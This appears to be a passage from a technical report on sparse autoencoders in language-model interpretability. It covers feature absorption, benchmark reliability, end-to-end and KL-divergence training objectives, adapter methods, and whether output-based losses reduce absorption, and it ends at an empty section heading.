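Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to about 1,000. Absorption fell as L0 increased and rose with dictionary size for every type, though only slightly for one hierarchical design. Both trends match the results of the original test on Gemma Scope.

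Absorption tends to fall as L0 rises, so a change in sparsity is easy to mistake for a better objective. If a new training method gives an SAE with an L0 of 100 and the baseline has an L0 of 40, the new SAE would probably have less absorption even if its objective did nothing to reduce it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with each method across an L0 range of 20 to 200, with directly comparable baselines, and checking whether one method does better at the same L0. The dictionaries should also be the same size.

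Raising L0 until absorption disappears can introduce other errors. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which 11 features were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, and with an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures. The true number of active features in a language model is unknown, so a researcher can't tell from the absorption score alone whether raising L0 has brought the SAE closer to the true features or replaced one error with another.

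Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers filter letters differently. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) averages only over letters for which the probe has an F1 above 0.6. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter only if the latent's F1 is above 0.4. Filtering by the probe removes letters that the model represents poorly, which seems fair, but filtering by the latent could remove the letters that absorption has damaged most.

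The choice of model matters for a similar reason. In SAEBench, the tests that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption, gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model being worse at things like spelling, and base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

Even on a suitable model, the standard score covers only the first-letter spelling task and the few latents involved in it. The test also weights every vocabulary entry equally, however rare it is in real text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends the procedure from first letters to families of related concepts, but it still requires a label for each case. For a property without reliable labels, such as deception, a good result on first letters is only indirect evidence about absorption.

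### How large a difference is meaningful?

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports absorption scores for four layers of Gemma-2-2B. Its SAEs scored from 24 to 36 per cent, with a spread of about 20 points around each score. The paper also tested transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. At layer 10, the transcoder scored 28.6 ± 13.3 and the SAE 36.3 ± 20.2. The transcoder also had less absorption at layers 14 and 22, but much more at layer 18, where it scored 53.3 and the SAE 26.3.

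*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists the standard deviation across letters among SAEBench's outputs, and the ± figures are probably that. If so, and if all 26 letters count and are independent, the standard error of each average is about a fifth of the standard deviation. The gap at layer 10 is then about 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference, while the gap at layer 18 is about 4.5 times its standard error. Comparing the two methods letter by letter would be more sensitive, because some letters are harder for both.

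This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which can be large for other SAEBench tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran several of these tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The smallest difference between two single runs that he considers reliable ranged from 0.004 for the least noisy test to 0.086 for one of the noisiest. He also trained four similar SAE variants with three seeds each, and could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 measures, four of which were measures of reconstruction.

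Chanin, who is also the first author of *A is for Absorption*, left absorption out of this audit because it diagnoses a specific failure and isn't meant to measure general quality. The audit therefore gives no minimum reliable difference for the absorption score. But Karvonen and colleagues list absorption among the tests that clearly separate types of SAE, with hierarchical designs ahead by 30 to 40 per cent. A gap of that size is easier to trust than a gain of a few points from a small change to the loss, especially with only one training run per method.

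### Benchmarks with known features

Artificial data needs no probes or labels, because the researcher knows which features are present in every input. The toy models in the previous section had at most a few hundred features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never present together. About 34 features are present in each input.

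The benchmark compares each latent with the true feature whose direction is closest to its decoder column. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Absorption lowers recall for parent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that precision and recall trade off as L0 changes, as they do in language models, and that none of the five types of SAE they trained recovered the features perfectly. One type improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between the true features' directions, without learning the features themselves.

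The benchmark averages precision and recall over all latents and has no separate absorption rate, so low recall could have causes other than absorption. Its recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, so many features cannot have their own latent. But because the trees are known, a researcher could compare a parent latent's recall when a particular child is present with its recall when no child is present. That would detect absorption directly, including by children too common for the first-letter test's splitting rule.

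SynthSAEBench also assumes that features are fixed directions that add together. Because these conditions favour SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement: an SAE that fails it is unlikely to succeed on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there.

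## Training on the model's output distribution

A local SAE learns only to reconstruct the activations at its own layer, so it represents whatever most reduces squared error, including directions that the model hardly uses. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed training SAEs on the model's predictions instead. They wanted functionally important features, meaning those that matter for explaining the model's behaviour on text like its training data.

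### Why squared error can favour the wrong directions

Suppose an activation has a component of length 3 along a direction that no later layer uses, and a component of length 1 along a direction that helps decide the next word. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with both components and 0.6 without the second. If an SAE can use only one latent on this token, squared error is lower when it reconstructs the unused direction, because omitting that component adds 9 to the error and omitting the other adds 1. Output KL divergence is lower when it reconstructs the useful direction, because omitting the unused component adds nothing and omitting the useful one adds 0.226, as in the earlier two-word example.

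An SAE with enough latents could represent both directions. Braun and colleagues doubt this happens in practice, because larger dictionaries tend to split existing features into narrower ones. In the extreme case, every activation in the training data could have its own latent. Much of the dictionary could then represent fine distinctions in the text that don't affect the model's output.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tested whether the size of an error predicts its damage by adding random vectors to a model's activations and recording how much its cross-entropy loss changed. A vector's length was only weakly correlated with its effect, which could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. SAE errors aren't random vectors, so the correlation may be stronger or weaker for them.

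Braun and colleagues found a real example of an unimportant direction in the activations before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Activations vary more along this direction than along any other, and it nearly coincides with the direction of the extreme activations on the first token of each text. At every later position, the researchers replaced the component along this direction with one from a different text. This changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions along which activations vary most.

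A local SAE still reproduced this component accurately, and a visualisation of its dictionary showed a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from the direction. An SAE trained with one of the new losses had two latents in the same region and reproduced the component well only on the first token. The 593 latents are less than two per cent of the roughly 33,000 the local SAE used, so this example accounts for only a small part of the difference between the methods.

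### The end-to-end losses

To train an end-to-end SAE, researchers run the language model twice on each text, once normally and once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer. The first run gives the next-token distribution $y$ and the second gives $\hat{y}$. The simpler of the two losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|h\|_1$$

where $h$ is the list of latent strengths and $\phi$ is the sparsity weight divided by the length of the activation vector. The paper writes the modified distribution first. Read literally, that is the order that gave 0.311 instead of 0.226 in the earlier example. The gradient passes back through the later layers of the model, but training changes only the SAE.

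Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to resemble the original activation. It could lead to the right prediction by using some later layer in a way that the model normally doesn't. To make this less likely, the second loss also compares the activations at later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|h\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

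The SAE is at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers. At each later layer $k$, $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation when the SAE's reconstruction is substituted at layer $l$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the differences between them count in the loss. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the loss still doesn't directly penalize squared error at the SAE's own layer.

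Both losses keep the L1 penalty, and with it the pressure that rewards absorption.

The later-layer term brings back some of the problem with squared error, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may encourage the SAE to learn less important features. In GPT-2, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so an error in an unused direction at one layer largely carries over to the next and raises the loss there. The SAE that dropped the unimportant direction at layer 10 had a $\beta$ of 0.05, compared with 2.5 at layer 6. This low weight may have made the direction easier to drop.

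### What the experiment on GPT-2 small found

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens and 46,080 latents for 768-dimensional activations. For closer study, they picked three layer 6 SAEs that raised the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts.

| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in cross-entropy | Length of reconstruction relative to original | Training time |
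|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end, KL only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 11 h 24 min |

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the KL-only SAE to reach the same loss. The SAE with the later-layer term had a higher L0 than the KL-only SAE but increased cross-entropy less. Across all runs, the two end-to-end methods had a similar trade-off between L0 and loss. At any L0 from 50 to 300, their increase in cross-entropy was less than 45 per cent of the local SAE's.

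Extra training doesn't seem to explain this advantage. Braun and colleagues gave the local SAE twice as much data and, in a separate test, a dictionary two-thirds larger. Neither change noticeably improved its trade-off. They also found the same advantage in TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories.

Some advantage was to be expected, though, because the end-to-end SAEs were trained on almost the same quantity that the comparison measures. Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so optimising for that directly makes sense. This is a good reason to care about the measure, but a high score doesn't establish that the latents match the features the model uses.

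The new latents were at least as easy to interpret, judging by an automated test in which one language model describes a latent and another predicts its activations from the description. At similar L0, the test showed no difference between the local SAEs and those with the later-layer term. At similar cross-entropy, the SAEs with the later-layer term scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, but not clearly higher at layer 10. Each score came from about 200 latents.

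End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. The difference was largest at layer 2, where training time rose from 3 hours 45 minutes to about 12.5 hours. End-to-end training takes longer because it runs every layer of the model, plus a backward pass through all the layers after the SAE, while local training runs only the layers up to the SAE.

### The same predictions by a different route

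The KL-only SAE preserved the model's predictions but had much higher squared error than the local SAE at every later layer, so the model was reaching a similar output through different activations. Adding the later-layer term brought errors in the last layers very close to those of the local SAE.

Part of the difference is in scale. The KL-only SAE's reconstructions were on average only 31 per cent as long as the original activations at layer 6, and 15 per cent as long at layer 10. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so a reconstruction that has the right direction but is too short can still produce nearly the right output. Output KL divergence therefore penalises shrinkage much less than squared error does. Under squared error, a reconstruction with perfect direction but 31 per cent of the right length would have an error of almost half the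 activation's squared length. The L1 penalty favours shrinkage, because it is lower when all the latents are weaker.

Shrinkage is still harmful, because later layers add their outputs to the residual stream at full size, and these outweigh the shrunken reconstruction. It also explains only part of the difference between the reconstructed and original activations. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the match improved greatly, but the overall pattern across SAE types and layers remained. The end-to-end SAEs also reproduced the directions of the original activations less accurately.

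The researchers then trained each type of SAE twice with different random seeds and matched each latent's decoder direction to the closest one in the other run. The two local SAEs learned similar directions, as did the two with the later-layer term. The two KL-only SAEs learned quite different directions, though their L0 and cross-entropy were nearly the same. Evidently many different dictionaries preserve the model's predictions about equally well.

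This disagreement between runs is a serious problem for using the KL-only loss to find the model's own features. If the latents tracked features that the model uses, two runs on the same model should find many of the same ones. The disagreement shows that output KL divergence and sparsity together are not enough to determine the dictionary. Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the features are right, because local SAEs also agree and may only share the same bias towards large components.

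According to Olmo and colleagues, a related weakness is that end-to-end latents influence the model's output less than latents from standard SAEs do. They cite a suggestion by Lee and Heimersheim that end-to-end training exploits parts of activation space that the model doesn't normally use.

### A short fine-tune at the end of training

Karvonen asked whether the whole of training needs the output loss. His method trains an SAE on squared error as usual and adds output KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5 to 10 per cent of a typical training run. In this last stage the reconstruction loss is

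$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(f(\hat{x}), f(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $f$ gives the model's output probabilities from an activation. The two terms can differ enormously in size. In his experiments, squared error was 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. He therefore resets $\alpha$ at each batch to the squared error divided by the KL divergence.

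If the squared error on a batch is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 500, which scales the KL term to 100. The average of the two terms then equals the original squared error, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the first stage should still have about the right weight. L0 still drifted somewhat in ReLU SAEs, so Karvonen added a small controller that raises or lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1 per cent at a time to keep L0 near its target.

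The training code has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise $\alpha$ times the KL divergence would equal the squared error, and the model's output would have no influence on the gradient. With $\alpha$ held constant, a one per cent fall in KL divergence reduces the loss as much as a one per cent fall in squared error, regardless of their units.

Substituting an SAE's reconstruction for the model's activations increases the cross-entropy loss. This fine-tuning reduced that increase by 20 to 50 per cent, so an increase of 0.10 would fall to between 0.05 and 0.08.

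Karvonen also compared fine-tuning with full end-to-end training on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens and about 65,000 latents for each. Fine-tuning matched or beat end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token and took about half the time. With 20, fine-tuning did worse and hadn't finished converging. With 160, training on squared error alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better.

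Karvonen's end-to-end baseline in this comparison combines KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer, whereas the second loss of Braun and colleagues uses squared error only at later layers. They mention adding an own-layer term as possible future work. The comparison therefore shows that using Karvonen's combined loss briefly can replace using it throughout training, but it doesn't establish the same for the loss of Braun and colleagues.

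The training setup may also have biased the comparison. Karvonen didn't retune the learning rate for end-to-end training, and trained every method on the text in the same order, without the usual shuffling of activations. Shuffling is possible with squared error but not with output KL divergence, which requires running whole passages through the model.

The own-layer term seems to affect the reconstruction more than the predictions. In a separate test, fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same validation loss as the combination, but much higher squared error. This fits the earlier finding that many reconstructions lead to similar predictions.

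The main argument for the short version is that it needs less compute. Training on output KL divergence roughly quadruples the compute spent running the language model, because each step needs two forward passes and a backward pass. For an SAE in the middle of the model, the compute doubles again because the forward pass can't stop at the SAE's layer. Six locally trained SAEs can share one set of collected activations, but end-to-end training has to run the model separately for each SAE. Karvonen estimates that training six SAEs end-to-end can therefore take up to 48 times as much compute as collecting activations. The effect on total training time depends on how large the SAEs are compared with the model.

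On SAEBench, the fine-tuned SAEs improved on some tests and got worse on others. The changes were larger for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

The same KL divergence can also train the language model while the SAE stays fixed. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer computes $Wx + ABx$. If $W$ is 2,000 by 2,000 and the adapter has rank 16, training adjusts 64,000 parameters instead of four million.

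Chen and colleagues insert a trained SAE into the model, freeze it, and train the adapters to bring the predictions back towards those of the original model. On Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of training closed 30 to 55 per cent of the cross-entropy gap, with larger gains in bigger models. They adapted only the layers after these SAEs, because changes to earlier layers could alter how many latents fire. With a TopK SAE the number of active latents is fixed, so they could adapt every layer.

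Chen and colleagues also compared the speed of this method with that of KL-only end-to-end training with TopK. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK SAE with adapters reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 in 12 hours, while the end-to-end SAE took 243 hours to reach the same loss. On Llama-3.2-1B the advantage was smaller, and the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model. They caution that the end-to-end SAEs may not have converged after more than a week and that a better learning rate might have sped them up.

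Unlike KL-only end-to-end SAEs, the adapted models kept activations after the SAE close to those of the unmodified model, and slightly closer than before adaptation. However, the loss got worse on 37 per cent of tokens.

Errors compound when researchers insert SAEs at several layers at once, as they may want to do to trace a computation through the model. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the cross-entropy was 7.83, and adapters reduced it to 2.78. However, the adapted model is no longer exactly the original, which may be unacceptable for some purposes, such as checking a particular deployed model.

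Karvonen tested how far these gains overlap. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapters on every layer of the language model and much better than adapters only on the layers after the SAE. Placing either a small linear map or a small network directly after the SAE achieved about 60 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning, but adding either to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further gain. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights achieved over half of the gain from fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues similarly found that adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88 per cent of the improvement from adapting all later layers.

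Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected source of error, although the experiments don't identify it. A map placed after the SAE recovers most of the gain, even though it cannot change which latents fire or how strongly. An SAE can therefore become substantially more faithful to the model's predictions without any change in what its latents respond to, which limits what we can learn about features from better fidelity.

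### Gradient and Jacobian SAEs

Olmo and colleagues use the model's output to choose which latents fire, but leave squared error as the training loss. Their Gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that ranks latents by expected effect as well as strength. If $z_i$ is the value the encoder gives latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder column, the ranking score is

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)|\big)$$

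Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the language model's cross-entropy loss as a function of the activation, and $\beta$ is a fixed weight unrelated to the one in the end-to-end loss. The dot product estimates how quickly the loss would change if the activation moved along the latent's direction.

Suppose two latents have values of 2.0 and 0.9, and their dot products with the gradient are 0.00001 and 0.00005. Ordinary TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the first. With $\beta$ at 100,000, the value used in the experiments, the scores are 4.0 and 5.4, so the Gradient SAE keeps the second. That latent still contributes at its original value of 0.9, because the score affects only the selection. Unselected latents receive no gradient, so training gradually favours directions with a large effect on the output.

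On GPT-2 small, Gradient SAEs were about as good as TopK SAEs at reconstruction and damaged the model's predictions slightly less at the same sparsity. With 32 active latents per token, 34 per cent of the Gradient SAEs' latents never fired, compared with 43 per cent for TopK SAEs and 29 per cent for end-to-end SAEs.

The SAEs differed more when the researchers steered the model by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation. Each direction favours certain output words, and on average the probability of those words rose over five times as much for Gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs. Chen and colleagues object that the established practice is to compare steering's effect on relevant and irrelevant texts, which this test doesn't do. Three human raters who didn't know which SAE each latent came from judged the Gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable, and the end-to-end latents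 slightly less so.

The ranking uses the gradient of the loss on the actual next token, so whether a latent fires on one token can depend on the token that follows it. This makes latents awkward to use as detectors. Running the SAE also requires a forward and a backward pass through the later layers.

Jacobian SAEs address a different part of the problem, the computation inside one layer. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train two TopK SAEs together, one on the input and one on the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They want each output latent to depend on only a few input latents, so that a person could follow how the MLP computes it. They are partly motivated by absorption, which they think is unlikely to be a property of the model's own computation.

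The Jacobian $J$ is a table of sensitivities. Its entry $J_{ij}$ gives the rate at which output latent $i$ changes as input latent $j$ changes. The loss adds the absolute sizes of all these entries to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \|y-\hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

In this formula $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output. With tens of thousands of latents on each side, the full table is far too large to compute for every token. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries matter, or 1,024 when $k$ is 32. Farnik and colleagues derived a direct formula for these entries. Training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

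On Pythia models, the extra term greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. Interpretability scores were similar, and fidelity fell only slightly at a suitable $\lambda$. A small entry guarantees only that a slight change in the input latent has little effect on the output latent, so the researchers also tested larger changes. When they lowered input latents by 1 (the median strength was 2.5), the Jacobian entry closely predicted the change in the output latent for 97.7 per cent of pairs.

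In a control that repeated the training on a model with random weights, the Jacobian stayed much less sparse. This suggests that the method detects structure the model learned in training. So far the method covers one MLP at a time, and its loss has no term for the model's final predictions. Unlike an ordinary TopK SAE, it trains for sparse connections between latents as well as sparse latent activations.

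### Output-based losses in 2026

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applies a looser version of the idea to whole steps in a model's written reasoning. The SAE compresses a step into sparse latents, and the reconstruction loss is the cross-entropy of the step's actual tokens when a decoder regenerates the step. An L1 penalty limits the latents, and its weight adapts to reach a target sparsity. A low reconstruction loss means that the latents contain enough information to recover the wording. Unlike output KL divergence, this loss doesn't compare the model's predictions before and after a substitution.

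*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses output KL divergence to evaluate sparse features. It replaces one layer's activations with their sparse reconstruction, runs the remaining layers unchanged, and measures the divergence from the original output. It then averages the result over all layers. Because only one layer is replaced at a time, the average doesn't include the compounding errors that Chen and colleagues found with several SAEs in place.

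*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares its own method, which decomposes the model's weights, with transcoders. The method is trained on output KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained layer by layer on squared error, so the method could do better because of its training objective alone. To control for this, the researchers retrained the transcoders on output KL divergence too.

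They tested these transcoders under three conditions. In one, they replaced only one MLP. In the other two, they replaced every MLP and gave each transcoder either the original model's activations or activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. A transcoder that exactly reproduced its MLP's computation would do about equally well in all three. One that had learned another way to reach the right output could do well under its training condition and fail under the others, so this test is more demanding than measuring the increase in cross-entropy at a single layer.

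## Whether an output objective reduces absorption

Training an SAE on output KL divergence changes how its errors are weighted but keeps the pressure for sparsity. There is a simple argument that this can't remove the reward for absorption. The argument and the animal-elephant calculations below are this report's own inferences from the losses.

### Why the reward for absorption remains

The first premise is that absorption needn't change the reconstruction, as in the animal-elephant example. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes a more general case in which, whenever the child feature is present with strength $h$, the parent is present with strength $ch$. If the parent's direction is $d_{\text{gen}}$ and the child's is $d_{\text{sp}}$, two separate latents and one merged latent both add $h\,(c\,d_{\text{gen}} + d_{\text{sp}})$ to the reconstruction.

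The second premise is that output KL divergence depends on the latents only through the reconstruction, because the later layers of the language model receive only $\hat{x}$ from the SAE. If two SAEs produce the same $\hat{x}$ on a token, the model computes the same activations at every later layer and the same next-token distribution. The KL divergence is therefore equal for both SAEs. So are the later-layer term that Braun and colleagues add and the squared error that Karvonen combines with the KL divergence.

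Finally, the sparsity penalty does depend on the latents, and it is lower for the absorbed version. Braun and colleagues keep every decoder column at length one, so in the animal-elephant example the loss at absorption level $\delta$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = 0 + \phi\,\Big(0.4 + 0.1\big((1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\big)\Big)$$

The KL divergence is zero, and the rest of the loss falls from $0.6\,\phi$ without absorption to $0.541\,\phi$ with full absorption, as it does for a local SAE with the same penalty. TopK has no penalty. But if only one latent can fire on an elephant token and the output depends on both features, the KL divergence reaches zero only when the "elephant" latent carries both directions.

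The argument holds even when an SAE reconstructs activations poorly, because moving a parent's direction into a child's latent leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged, errors included. The argument also applies to some objectives that look quite different. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* trains each layer's latents to predict the next layer's latents, but the prediction first passes through a reconstructed activation, so the loss is the same for any two sets of latents with the same reconstruction. The argument doesn't apply to Jacobian SAEs, because their extra penalty acts on connections between the latents themselves.

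When the strengths of the parent and child features don't keep a fixed ratio, a single latent gets the parent's strength wrong on some tokens, and how heavily that error is penalized depends on the objective. KL divergence may discourage full absorption more than squared error does if the model's output is sensitive to how strongly "animal" is present, and less if the output depends only on whether the feature is present. Which case is more common can't be determined from the loss alone.

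### A child that gets no latent

The best reply to this argument is that the objective also influences which features get latents. The three premises can all be true, but they compare two SAEs that both have a latent for the child. A latent for "elephant" helps a local SAE whenever that direction is large enough to matter for squared error, but it helps an end-to-end SAE only if the direction affects the model's output. An SAE without an "elephant" latent has nothing that can absorb "animal" on elephant tokens.

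Suppose the output on elephant tokens depends on "animal" but not on "elephant". The output objective then prevents absorption. The SAE with the lowest loss under the KL-only objective has a single latent, which fires on every animal. Its KL divergence is zero and its penalty is $0.5\,\phi$, compared with $0.541\,\phi$ for absorption. Ignoring shrinkage, a local SAE with $\lambda = 0.2$ would have a loss of 0.2 if it dropped "elephant" and 0.108 if it absorbed "animal", so it would favor absorption.

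The result is less encouraging when the output on an elephant token depends on "elephant" but not on "animal". The SAE can then leave the animal direction out of that token's reconstruction, so that the "animal" latent stays off and no other latent supplies that direction.

| What the output depends on, for elephant tokens | Cheapest solution under the KL-only loss | Penalty | "Animal" latent on an elephant | Absorption? |
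|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" only | No "elephant" latent | $0.5\,\phi$ | Fires | No |
| Both | "Elephant" latent carries both directions | $0.541\,\phi$ | Off | Yes |
| "Elephant" only | Animal direction left out | $0.5\,\phi$ | Off | No |

In the last row, the latent is unreliable as a detector because it misses every elephant, just as an absorbed latent would. An absorption score wouldn't count those misses, because no other latent supplies the missing direction. A lower absorption score under an output objective could therefore mean either that the parent latent has become more reliable or that the SAE has stopped representing the parent on those tokens.

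The reply is strongest for the KL-only loss. Adding squared error at the SAE's own layer again penalizes dropping a direction that the output doesn't use. Adding it at later layers does too, because an error in the residual stream largely carries forward. The combined losses therefore restore some of the reason to have an "elephant" latent, which could then be subject to absorption.

The two arguments imply different results for SAEs with the same sparsity and dictionary size. If the first argument fully explains absorption, end-to-end and local SAEs should absorb about equally, and a short fine-tune on KL divergence should change little. If the reply is right, end-to-end SAEs should absorb less, but only where the child features have little effect on the output. Neither argument implies that end-to-end SAEs will absorb more than local ones.

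The reply would not help much with the well-documented case from *A is for Absorption*. There, the latent that absorbed "starts with S" fires on variants of the word "short". The word the model has just read usually matters a great deal for predicting what comes next, so end-to-end training would favor keeping that latent. The reply is more promising for distinctions that are common in text but make little difference to the prediction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of latents for commas, periods and question marks replacing a "punctuation" latent, even though the model may use the general category.

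### Less clustered dictionaries

Braun and colleagues found evidence that output-based training leads to fewer fine distinctions. For each latent, they measured the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the most similar other direction in the same dictionary. Among the three SAEs at layer 6 with similar cross-entropy, the average similarity was 0.166 lower for the KL-only SAE than for the local one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.163 to 0.168). For the SAE with the later-layer term, it was only 0.04 lower than for the local one (0.037 to 0.043).

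They use this measure as a proxy for splitting, which makes sense. In the model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, all children keep their parent's decoder direction and divide its tokens between them, so any two have a cosine similarity of 1.

The measure is much less useful for absorption. In the animal-elephant example, full absorption raises the similarity between the two columns from 0 to 0.71. But the "short" latent's column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, while the main latent's has about 0.6. If the two columns have nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is about 0.12 × 0.6, or 0.07. Each latent probably has a much closer neighbour for some other reason, and the measure counts only the closest one. An SAE could therefore absorb first letters into hundreds of word latents and hardly change the average.

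Similarity between neighbouring latents behaves unexpectedly even as a measure of splitting. Among SAEs of the same type, those with fewer latents in use had more similar neighbours, although one would expect them to split features less. Braun and colleagues suggest that similarity may depend much more on sparsity or on how well the SAE preserves the output. Their three main SAEs differ a lot in sparsity, so some of the 0.166 may come from that.

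A two-dimensional map of decoder directions compares the latents of the local SAE with those of the SAE with the later-layer term. In one region, the local SAE had 31 latents and the other SAE had 20. The local SAE's latents distinguished phrases such as "goes by", "led by" and "killed by", while the other SAE's latents fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. A region for the word "at" showed a similar pattern, with 19 latents from the local SAE and 11 from the other.

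The reply expects an output objective to drop distinctions like these. If an SAE has a latent for "led by", its general "by" latent may fail to fire on that phrase, so dropping the specific latent removes one opportunity for absorption. But Braun and colleagues picked the regions by eye, largely because one type of SAE dominated them, and some of the other regions suggest the opposite. In a region mostly for the marker between documents, the end-to-end SAE had 48 latents and the local SAE had two. In another region, the end-to-end SAE's latents may have been more specific than the local SAE's. The paper also gives no recall figures for the general latents, so we don't know whether the broader "by" latents fire on all the cases they seem to cover.

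### Absorption scores for end-to-end SAEs

Karvonen used SAEBench to compare SAEs trained on squared error alone for 475 million tokens, on squared error followed by 25 million tokens of fine-tuning, and end-to-end for 500 million tokens. The end-to-end SAEs had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several tests, including the one for absorption, where a worse score means more absorption.

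The other three tests on which the end-to-end autoencoders did worse all measure whether concepts can be separated. RAVEL checks whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept loses more accuracy than classifiers for other concepts. The third test checks whether switching off the latents responsible for a misleading correlation removes it from a classifier. Poor results on all three suggest that the end-to-end latents were more mixed in general, not only that child latents fired in place of their parents.

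This is the most relevant evidence available, and it goes against the idea that output KL divergence reduces absorption. The training setup fixed the number of active latents, so a difference in L0, the usual confounder, doesn't explain the result. But Karvonen doesn't give the size of the absorption gap in his discussion or mention repeating the runs with different seeds. His end-to-end loss also includes squared error at the SAE's own layer, so the comparison doesn't test the KL-only loss, where the reply is strongest.

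The results for short fine-tuning are less clear. Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEBench SAEs for 15 million tokens. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on RAVEL and on sparse probing, which tests how well single latents match labelled concepts, but got worse at removing misleading correlations. TopK SAEs changed less. They got better at removing misleading correlations and on targeted perturbation, but worse on RAVEL. However, fine-tuning the SAEs he had trained from scratch slightly reduced performance on the two tests where the SAEBench TopK SAEs had improved, so it is hard to draw conclusions from either change. He doesn't single out absorption as a test that fine-tuning clearly improved or worsened.

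A small effect on absorption would be unsurprising. Undoing absorption requires the parent's encoder to respond to the child's tokens again and the child's decoder to lose the parent's direction. Fine-tuning changed the decoder more than the encoder in three of the four configurations Karvonen examined, all except the ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents. These are overall figures for the weights, so they don't rule out a larger change in the few latents that matter for a particular parent.

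### Do correlated tokens explain the result?

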